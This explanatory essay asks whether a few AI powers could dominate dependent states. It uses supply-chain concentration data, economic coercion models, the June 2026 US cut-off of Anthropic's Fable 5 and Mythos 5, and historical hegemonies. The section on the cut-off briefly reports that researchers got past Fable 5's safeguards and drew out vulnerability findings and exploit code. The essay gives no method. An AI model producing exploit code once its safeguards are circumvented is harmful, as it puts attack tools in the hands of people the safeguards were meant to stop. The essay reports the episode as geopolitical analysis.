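# Can a few AI-controlling states or firms dominate dependent states for decades?

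## What would dominance by a few AI powers mean, and how concentrated is AI today?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, comes from a small number of organisations. These developers train large models on many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. Most of the leading developers are American, and their nearest challengers are Chinese. Governments and businesses almost everywhere else rent AI services from abroad, buy chips that foreign firms design and make, or download models that someone else trained.

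Observers disagree about whether a lead in AI can turn into lasting control of other states. In January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged middle powers to work together so that hegemons would not crush them, and *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, applied his plea to AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal describes one possible future among several, in which the middle powers never catch up because frontier models continue to need enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital while AI also speeds up its own development. Many governments hope instead that a strong position in one part of the supply chain, or wide use of AI across the economy, will matter as much as inventing the models.

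### What would count as dominance

A dominant coalition consists of the few states or firms that control the most advanced AI and act together towards others. A dependent state relies on AI, chips or computing services that an outside power can withdraw. Such a coalition dominates only if, for decades, its members cooperate with one another and other states are subordinate to them.

Cooperation among the AI powers matters because competition for customers would undo the threat of losing access. If one power withdraws its AI services from a small state to force a change of policy, and a second power offers a replacement, the small state need not give way. It has an outside option, meaning something it can still obtain if it refuses the terms on offer. The powers can quarrel about trade or territory and still cooperate in this sense, as long as they do not help states that another power is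 pressuring.

A government is subordinate if it repeatedly changes policies it cares about, such as its taxes, weapons purchases or votes in international bodies, because it fears losing access to AI. A single concession in a trade negotiation is ordinary bargaining. ECFR describes a borderline case in which the United States used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies. Britain would count as subordinate only if it kept yielding to such pressure.

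Two or three decades is a sensible minimum duration for dominance, since an order of that length outlasts the leaders who set it up and many generations of chips. This requires much less than lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time, so an order that collapsed after forty years would still count as dominance.

A single world ruler would have no partners to keep in line, but would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others, including the other great powers. Members of a coalition only have to be much stronger than the states outside it.

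An empire runs the internal affairs of the peoples under it by appointing governors, collecting taxes and writing laws, while a hegemon mainly controls how other states behave abroad. In the late Republic, the Mediterranean kings who accepted Rome's leadership governed their own kingdoms, but they could not join alliances hostile to Rome or start offensive wars without the Senate's consent, and Rome usually annexed those who tried. Dominance through AI would probably begin closer to hegemony, because cutting off a service punishes a government without replacing it. The distinction could blur if a foreign company's models ran a country's tax office and hospitals, because a threat to withdraw them could be used to control much of the country's internal affairs.

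Ordinary inequality does not give one state command over another. Norway, for example, is far richer than Moldova but does not tell it what to do. Even a state with overwhelming military strength is not a hegemon if it cannot direct what other states do with their armies and alliances.

### Three forms it could take

In one version of such dominance, the United States leads and its allies follow. Washington could not run this order alone, because Dutch companies make essential chipmaking machines, Taiwanese companies make most of the advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. All three places could withhold these supplies, but they would also be customers for American models. They would be junior members of the coalition if they had enough say over its decisions, and otherwise dependents with leverage.

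Joint dominance by the United States and China would leave everyone else with the fewest alternatives. Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", and ECFR estimates that the two countries host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. But this form of dominance is also the furthest from how the two powers behave now, since they use their positions against each other. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in 2024 China banned exports of gallium, a metal used in chips, to the United States (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). While that rivalry lasts, a small state can often play one supplier off against the other.

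Companies could also lead. Segal points out that they could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxation or content rules. They have the money to act independently. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. It is less clear how free they are from state control. When the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026, it was designated a supply chain risk, even as American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. The state could punish the firm but also needed its product. In China, Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command. An order led by firms would therefore be largely American and would need Washington's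 tolerance.

### Who controls each layer of the supply chain

An AI service is the product of a long supply chain, and mostly different parties control the chain's early and late stages.

**Chip-making machines.** Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet light scanners needed to print the finest circuits on silicon. This is a chokepoint in the strict sense, a step whose few suppliers can block everyone else. Other equipment comes from a wider group of companies, and Akimitsu puts the top five makers' share at 70%. The machines also depend on refined materials, many of which come mainly from China.

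**Chips.** The American company Nvidia designs most AI processors. Its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supply much of the rest. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one working unit.

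**Data centres.** Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They use part of it and rent out the rest. No company controls electricity in the same way, but access to it determines who can build data centres. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for a connection to the grid, according to Akimitsu.

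**Models.** Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Alibaba train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from the cloud companies one layer up, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). How a developer releases a model also affects who controls it afterwards. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, developers offered 45 through an interface to their own servers, which they can close to any customer. The next largest group was open-weight models with no restrictions on use, which anyone can download and run and developers cannot easily take back.

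**Applications.** A very large number of firms make chatbots, coding tools and hospital software, and a new firm can enter cheaply, but it still rents the computing infrastructure it runs on. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how a company that already owns a cloud platform and has a large customer base can reserve scarce processors for itself, give developers credits to spend on its cloud, and build its own model into software people already use. The same company may rent infrastructure to the firms that build on its platform, invest in them and compete with them.

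### Concentration on one scale

Specialists usually measure each of these layers in different units, which makes them hard to compare. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, put them on one scale with data as of July 2026. He used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities apply to mergers. If participant *i* holds a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of a market, then

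HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*²

On the index, a market with one seller scores 10,000 and a market with four equal sellers scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score. American agencies treat any score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Where a source groups small participants together, Akimitsu leaves out their squared shares, so his figures are minimums.

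| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized holders | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 | firms |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 | firms |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 | firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 | firms |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | firms |
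| Extreme ultraviolet scanners | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 | firms |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 | countries |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 | countries |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 | countries |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 | countries |

Akimitsu finds that concentration rises from the user towards the physical inputs. Public debate about AI monopoly is mostly about the models, where his concentration index is lowest.

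The last column of the table matters because Akimitsu counts firms in the upper rows and countries in the lower ones. He acknowledges that counting by country changes the picture for models. The index for organisations that produce frontier models is about 490 by firm but 5,539 by nationality, which is higher than the index for memory. Cloud services also look more concentrated by country, since the three largest providers are all American and their combined 63% share gives an index of at least 3,969. Models and clouds therefore look dispersed only when counted by firm. For dominance by states, most of the chain is concentrated, though in different countries at different steps.

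Some of the numbers are also weaker evidence than they appear. The figure of 5,539 is based on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026, and the counts for 2025, the last full year, give about 4,000. The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, so it excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. The scores for packaging and for cobalt, rare-earth and graphite processing are the leader's share squared, so they add no information beyond that share. These limitations don't change the main point about chipmaking, where one or two suppliers dominate several steps by any count.

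Akimitsu also argues that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, its supplier can do more harm by refusing to sell than by raising the price. A price rise affects the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of it, so doubling the price of a metal that makes up 1% of a chip's cost raises that cost by about 1%. Gallium's share is even smaller, so a Chinese price rise would barely change chipmakers' costs, while a refusal to sell could stop production.

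Geology doesn't explain most of the concentration in minerals either. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has 1.3% of the reserves, and it processes 93% of the graphite but has 32% of the reserves. Other countries could build refineries, but Akimitsu expects that to take years, and a dominant supplier can cut its prices until a newcomer fails.

### National shares of compute, models and money

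The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. All other countries combined have about 18%. The estimate is based on customs records and Chinese production data. Writers still often quote older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which sampled large computing clusters.

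China's share is the less certain of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because outsiders can see so little of the country's computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing capacity based on a widely used Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. That implies a national total near 2 million, not far above the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. Even a large error in the Chinese total would not bring China level with the United States.

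Counts of models show a closer race between the US and China, but they differ on which country leads. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable American models for 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. Akimitsu lists 79 Chinese frontier models for that year and 68 American. Both draw on Epoch AI's databases, so the difference must come from which models each includes, and neither ranking is strong evidence of who leads. In both counts, the rest of the world produces few models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

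The widest gap is in money. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on the Stanford survey. These figures understate China's effort because they leave out government guidance funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz. Even that total is less than American private investors spent in 2025 alone. Epoch AI finds a similar gap in revenue, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Despite these gaps, the American lead in quality was modest in March 2026, when Stanford HAI put the best American model 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival.

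### From a large share to power over others

A chip's host country, owner and user can all be different. For example, an American cloud company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a customer in Japan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's and does not track their location, whereas the customs estimate tracks where chips went but not who uses them. The host government can seize the building or cut its electricity, and the owner can end the contract, so the user has access only while both allow it.

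A country's share of AI computing power can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate, about half of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the last nine months. A country that stopped buying would lose half its share in that time, and a country with enough money and willing suppliers could gain share almost as fast. The United States' current 72% comes more from recent purchases than from long accumulation, and the country would have to keep buying at an enormous rate to hold it.

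A large market share does not by itself give a state power over others. ASML has the whole market for the most advanced chip-making machines, but the Netherlands does not dominate the world. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging has not made the United States obey Taiwan. To compel obedience, the holder of a large share must be able to stop supply to a chosen target, the target must have no tolerable substitute, and the holder must be able to bear the loss of business and any retaliation. Akimitsu grants that even a firm with a large share may be unable to raise its price where newcomers can enter easily or the buyer is itself powerful. The same caution applies to the American share of compute, because two governments might look identical in a table of national shares but differ in how easily they can refuse a demand from Washington. A government that uses American AI for office work can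 refuse and put up with worse software, while one that has handed its air defence to an American model has far less room to do so.

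## How does control of AI become power over other states?

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) gave the classic account of how trade turns into power. In the 1930s Germany gained great influence over its smaller neighbours, although they traded with it by choice and profited from doing so. Hirschman explained that both sides can gain from trade that one of them needs far more than the other. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's. Losing that trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany, so Bulgarian ministers had reason to please Germany in matters unrelated to trade.

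Hirschman argues that a country's dependence on trade with another grows with what it gains from the trade and with how long and painful the adjustment to losing it would be. Dependence also grows with the number of its citizens who make their living from the trade, because they will press their government to concede. The same applies to AI. A tax office that has used a foreign model to process returns for five years may have lost the clerks who used to do the work. In a dispute, local software firms that built their products on the same model would be among the first to call for a settlement.

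### The most a supplier can demand

A state under pressure can comply and keep its supplies, or refuse and do without them. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, treat the gap between those two outcomes as the source of power. A demand can succeed only if meeting it would hurt the target less than losing the supplies. One of their examples is the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves while speculators were attacking the pound. Britain was a close ally and a nuclear power, but it had no other lender at that moment, and it withdrew its troops from the canal.

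The American threat worked without being carried out. That makes this kind of power hard to study, because the most effective threats leave the least evidence. Most recorded cut-offs are cases where a threat failed or the supplier had a purpose other than bargaining.

A supplier can widen the gap between its product and the alternatives by charging low prices, which make its own product more attractive and the alternatives worse. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, argue that China can gain power by subsidising its exports, because cheap goods keep foreign factories too small to replace Chinese ones later. Cheap AI services could have a similar effect. A government that can rent an excellent model cheaply has no pressing reason to fund a national one, so any national model stays a poor substitute.

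Threats are also stronger in combination. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a great power's leverage mainly to its ability to coordinate threats across several economic relationships at once. The United States is well placed to do this with AI, since its companies sell the processors, rent out the data centres and train the models. A government that could tolerate losing one chatbot might yield if refusing also meant losing its cloud accounts and waiting longer for its next order of chips.

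Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that most economic threats are weak, because the supplier controls too little of the market or the target can easily buy elsewhere. Western sanctions on Russian oil did less damage than their designers hoped because China and India bought so much of it.

### Denying access and watching traffic

Hirschman wrote about trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks that connect almost everyone, such as the internet and the international payments system. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each newcomer wants to join the network that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny others access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and observe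 what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has served both purposes. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. To do such things, a state needs not only a hub on its territory but also laws that let it give orders to the hub's operator and agencies able to use what they learn.

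A rented AI model resembles a hub in both respects. It runs on the supplier's servers, so the supplier receives every request and can refuse any of them. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. It later promised to alert American officials to significant patterns of misuse and to show them its reports on hostile users before publication. These measures target hackers and are not evidence that American officials read foreign governments' requests. But a foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating position with a rented model gives the text to a company subject to another state's courts.

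Using several suppliers protects a state against denial more than against surveillance. A ministry that splits its work between an American and a Chinese service is much harder to cut off, but two foreign companies can then see its documents. To escape both, it would have to run an open-weight model on its own machines, and it would still depend on a supplier for those machines.

How quickly a supplier can harm a country also depends on how the country gets its AI. A company can cut off access to a model it hosts on its own servers within hours. Chips that a country has already installed usually keep working, so refusing to sell more, as under American export controls, takes effect over months or years as the buyer falls behind. An open-weight model keeps working indefinitely, though its developer can withhold the next one. Cutting off access to hosted models is therefore the most useful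 of these options for a government that wants to force a decision within a week.

### What a cut-off costs

Trade economists have a standard way to estimate how much a country loses when some of its suppliers disappear. Suppose it buys AI services from several foreign suppliers whose products are similar but not identical. The cost *P* of one unit of the whole basket follows from the suppliers' separate prices:

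*P*<sup>1−σ</sup> = Σ *a<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1−σ</sup>

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the price that supplier *k* charges and *a<sub>k</sub>* reflects how useful its product is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily suppliers replace one another. It must be above 1, and a higher value means easier replacement. Each supplier's portion of the sum equals its share of the country's spending. If suppliers with a combined share *s* withdraw, the sum therefore shrinks to (1 − *s*) times its former size, and the cost of the basket changes by the factor

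*P*<sub>after</sub> / *P*<sub>before</sub> = (1 − *s*)<sup>−1/(σ−1)</sup>

Clayton and colleagues use this expression for a basket of foreign inputs. They estimate σ at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for most other goods and services. They give no value for AI, so the middle column below uses 3 as an illustration.

| Share of spending withdrawn | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
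|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times the cost | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 4.5 times | 1.8 times |

In the middle column, the cost rises slowly at first and then steeply. If a country buys 90% of its foreign AI from one power, reducing that share to 80% removes about 43% of the extra cost a cut-off would impose. A later reduction from 60% to 50% removes only another 8% of the original extra cost. The first steps of diversification reduce the dominant supplier's leverage the most, so a dependent state can become much safer without giving up most of its trade with that supplier.

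Clayton and colleagues' main example is Russia. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which in their view helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect. The example is suggestive at best, since Russia was also earning money from oil sales to Asia.

Two rivals that agreed to cut off the same states would have far more power together than the sum of what each has alone. Take a country that spends 60% of its foreign AI budget on American suppliers and 35% on Chinese ones, with σ at 3. Losing the American suppliers would raise its costs to 1.6 times their present level, losing the Chinese ones to 1.2 times, and losing both to 4.5 times. For the same reason, a small third supplier that stayed outside the agreement could take away much of the rivals' combined power.

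Domestic production limits the price increase further. Clayton and colleagues assume that a domestic product replaces foreign ones only half as easily as foreign ones replace each other. On that assumption, with σ at 3, a country that gets 20% of its AI at home and loses 90% of its foreign supply pays about 2.4 times as much as before, compared with 3.2 times for a country with no domestic supply. A country that gets half its AI at home pays about 1.6 times as much.

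These numbers apply to a country that has had time to adjust. Clayton and colleagues let buyers rearrange all their purchases and describe their estimates as medium-run. In the first days after a cut-off, a hospital whose software has stopped working may have no substitute at any price. The calculation also assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone who turns to them without changing their prices. That is reasonable when one small country loses its supplier, but much less so for AI if many countries lose theirs at once and compete for the same scarce processors.

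The value of σ probably varies a great deal between uses of AI. Someone who uses a model to summarise documents can switch to a slightly worse one and hardly notice. A bank that searches its own software for weaknesses has to find them before attackers do, so a second-best model may be of little use if the attackers have the best. A single average for "AI" would hide this variation, just as broad trade categories hide China's control of particular minerals.

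The largest omission is that the formula measures only the target's losses, whereas Hirschman's argument was about the difference between the two sides' losses. A supplier that would lose its best customers by punishing a small state may find the threat too expensive to carry out. The target also cannot retaliate in this model, because Clayton and colleagues allow only one power to make threats and leave the study of several competing powers to later work.

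### The American cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version.

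The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware.

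The stated reason was national security, but the letter gave no details. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the exercise with weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that they found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have known things it did not share. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere.

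Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes critics who wondered whether the administration was punishing the company again. Others replied that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its technology was. OpenAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon, so what happened to it next suggests that punishment was not the whole explanation.

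In late June the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its new GPT-5.6 models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the models to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models, but that review did not yet exist. OpenAI called its limits voluntary too, but *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also objected to them, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Critics in the same article describe an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no right of appeal.

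On the same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 for general release about a week later (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

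In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, by its own figures, but also refuses more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power for official research. It is uncertain how closely these promises match what officials demanded. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what the company had changed to address the concern about foreign users.

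Foreign politicians reacted while the models were still offline, and Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* collected their comments from several news agencies. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said that the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis warned of "digital colonization". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were trying out. Mark Carney was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to build alternatives and diversify.

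### What the cut-off proves

Governments that depend on American models now face a real risk of losing access. In a single evening, the US government stopped a commercial service used around the world, without a new law or a public explanation. The targets included citizens of America's closest allies. Nothing those allies did reversed the order, and it ended when American officials were satisfied.

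But no foreign government had to change a policy to get the models back. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic, an American company, made the concessions. The episode is good evidence that the United States can cut off others' access, but very weak evidence that it can make them obey by doing so, because it did not try.

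The June order was also a mild test of dependence. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for many organisations to rely on it, and customers could switch to Anthropic's previous models or a competitor's. In terms of the formula, most users lost little because the product had close substitutes. Tom's Hardware wrote that the order shut down government and private projects all over the world, which seems unlikely after so brief a release, even if some organisations had been using an earlier version of Mythos since April. Withdrawing every American model after five years of daily use would be far more serious.

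The order also hurt the supplier's side. American customers lost the models along with everyone else. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in a recent funding round, had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month. Kahn wrote that investors might now doubt whether it could stay at the forefront. The heads of other American technology companies lobbied for the models' return, arguing that the ban was weakening defences against cyberattacks. Part of the damage came from officials' decision to ban users by nationality, which forces a company to find out who each user is. A ban on one country could start with its government's accounts and its companies' billing addresses. Some people would evade such a ban by connecting through another country, but a finance ministry could hardly run its daily work that way.

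By the end of June the controls were more selective than at the start. Officials were approving individual organisations for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and American users of Mythos 5 regained access before foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig was advising companies to work out which of their staff and software could reach a restricted model. Such records would make a future cut-off less harmful to the supplier and easier to direct at a chosen target. The officials were trying to keep hacking tools from criminals and hostile states, but a government could use the same records to apply pressure over tariffs.

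Using the power also weakened it. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the software company Corridor, said that American firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, and several governments announced plans for alternatives. Clayton and colleagues had described this reaction in general terms that same month. In their model, a dominant power can gain by binding itself to rules, because customers who trust it do not spend money on alternatives. They interpret the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization partly as promises by the United States not to exploit its position too far. In June 2026 the United States had made no comparable promise about AI, and allies could not tell from any published rule when they might lose access again.

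### Are AI companies rulers or instruments?

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, and OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 without being ordered to, although it disliked them. Both companies had money, lawyers and public support, and Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time over a separate matter. This evidence suggests that the largest American developers do what their government wants whenever it insists.

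But the government does not always insist, and when it doesn't, the companies decide. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general sale and shared it with a limited group of companies and institutions. By early June about 200 firms had access, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft. For two months Anthropic's choices affected which of the world's banks and software makers could use the best available tool to find their own weaknesses. After the cut-off, Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common standard for judging how serious a breach of an AI model's safeguards is. If officials adopt that standard, the companies will have helped write the rule the government uses to decide whether to intervene next time.

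Ukraine's experience with Starlink is the best-known case of a company that seemed to act as a ruler. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, the Ukrainian army came to depend on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, for communications and for guiding drones. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the service had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on, and Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk also said that American sanctions on Crimea prevented him from providing the service without official approval, which would make the decision less his own.

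A second, more serious report remains in dispute. In July 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian advance, and that at least a hundred terminals lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The undisputed facts still show that a businessman could act on his own fears of escalation and refuse an army at war a service it had asked for. But he had the most freedom early in the war, when SpaceX was supplying Ukraine under loose and changing arrangements. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract for the service, which gave Washington a more formal say.

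Firms therefore have real discretion where their home government has no settled position, but much less once it acts. A dependent state has to stay on acceptable terms with both the firm and that government, because either can interrupt the service. A friendly firm cannot protect the state from a hostile administration, but it can sometimes protect it from misuse by refusing certain work, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

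Starlink may also offer a closer example than the June cut-off of access being used for bargaining. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off the service unless Ukraine signed an agreement on its minerals. Musk said this was false. Ukraine signed an agreement at the end of April, but in March the United States had also suspended weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing for several days. Even if the Starlink threat was real, there is no way to separate its effect on Ukraine's decision from the effect of the fear of losing American weapons and intelligence.

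## How long have comparable orders lasted, and what ended them?

No group of AI powers has yet dominated other states for even a few years, so evidence on how long such an order might last has to come from older orders. Two well-known theories in international relations predict different outcomes when power becomes concentrated.

Balance-of-power theory holds that states balance against any power strong enough to threaten the rest, either by building up their own strength or by forming alliances. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern advocate, thought the pattern held in every century on record. If he was right, middle powers would respond to a dominant AI coalition by working together, as Carney urged, and paying for their own models and data centres until the coalition lost its advantage.

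Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, predicts stability when one side is clearly stronger. Weak states rarely start wars they are sure to lose, and states that benefit from an order have little reason to overturn it. The theory predicts conflict when a large, dissatisfied state catches up with the leader. If that is right, the main danger to an American-led AI order would be China's progress, and the resentment of smaller states would hardly matter.

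The two theories disagree less than they seem to. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out in *The Balance of Power in World History* that one is about whether dominance forms and the other is about whether an unequal world is peaceful. Both could be right about the same order if weaker states began to balance against the leader only after it had started to decline.

The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, is the best-known evidence about rising challengers. It lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. Because it includes only cases with a serious challenger, it can't be used to estimate how often, or for how long, ruling powers went unchallenged.

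### How often one power came to dominate

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe, where Napoleon, Hitler and several earlier conquerors all failed to keep control of the continent. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and a book by Kaufman and colleagues present nine researchers' joint work on state systems outside modern Europe. The book's eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours (900–600 BCE), the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

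Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as control of other states' foreign policy, and they write that it was the outcome "over and over again" in these cases. Assyria subdued most of the Middle East, Rome took the whole Mediterranean, and the Chinese state of Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE.

In their wider count of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years, balanced and unbalanced outcomes are about equally common, according to *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019). The 7,500 years must be the combined lifetimes of separate systems, since the earliest states are little more than 5,000 years old. The smaller sample of eight systems, which mostly ended in hegemony, is enough to refute a universal law of balance, but it is a poor guide to how often hegemony occurs because the result depends so much on which systems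 are counted.

An even split doesn't mean a bid for dominance has a 50% chance of success, or that dominance is likely to last. A system in which one empire ruled for five centuries out of ten would give the same split as one in which hegemons rose and fell every twenty years. Still, the count is evidence against Waltz's claim. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books and found strong grounds in them for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

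### Why the weak failed to combine

States threatened by a conqueror are tempted to leave the burden of resistance to others, since they benefit whoever resists. Kaufman and colleagues expect this temptation to delay alliances until it is too late, and note that a conqueror can worsen the problem by buying off one opponent at a time. In the traditional history of Qin, for example, a Qin envoy in 313 BCE promised the southern state of Chu 600 *li* of land, enough for a small province, if it abandoned its alliance with Qi. Chu did so, and the envoy then claimed to have offered only six *li*.

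States also misjudge whom to fear. In 201–200 BCE Rhodes and Pergamum, two small Greek powers, feared the neighbouring kings of Macedon and Syria and asked distant Rome for help. Rome defeated both kings within about a decade, and by 168 BCE it had abolished the Macedonian monarchy and no Greek state could defy it. Governments in 2026 face a similar difficulty. Some see American AI companies as protection against China, others see cheap Chinese models as protection against Washington, and both groups may be strengthening a supplier that later dominates them.

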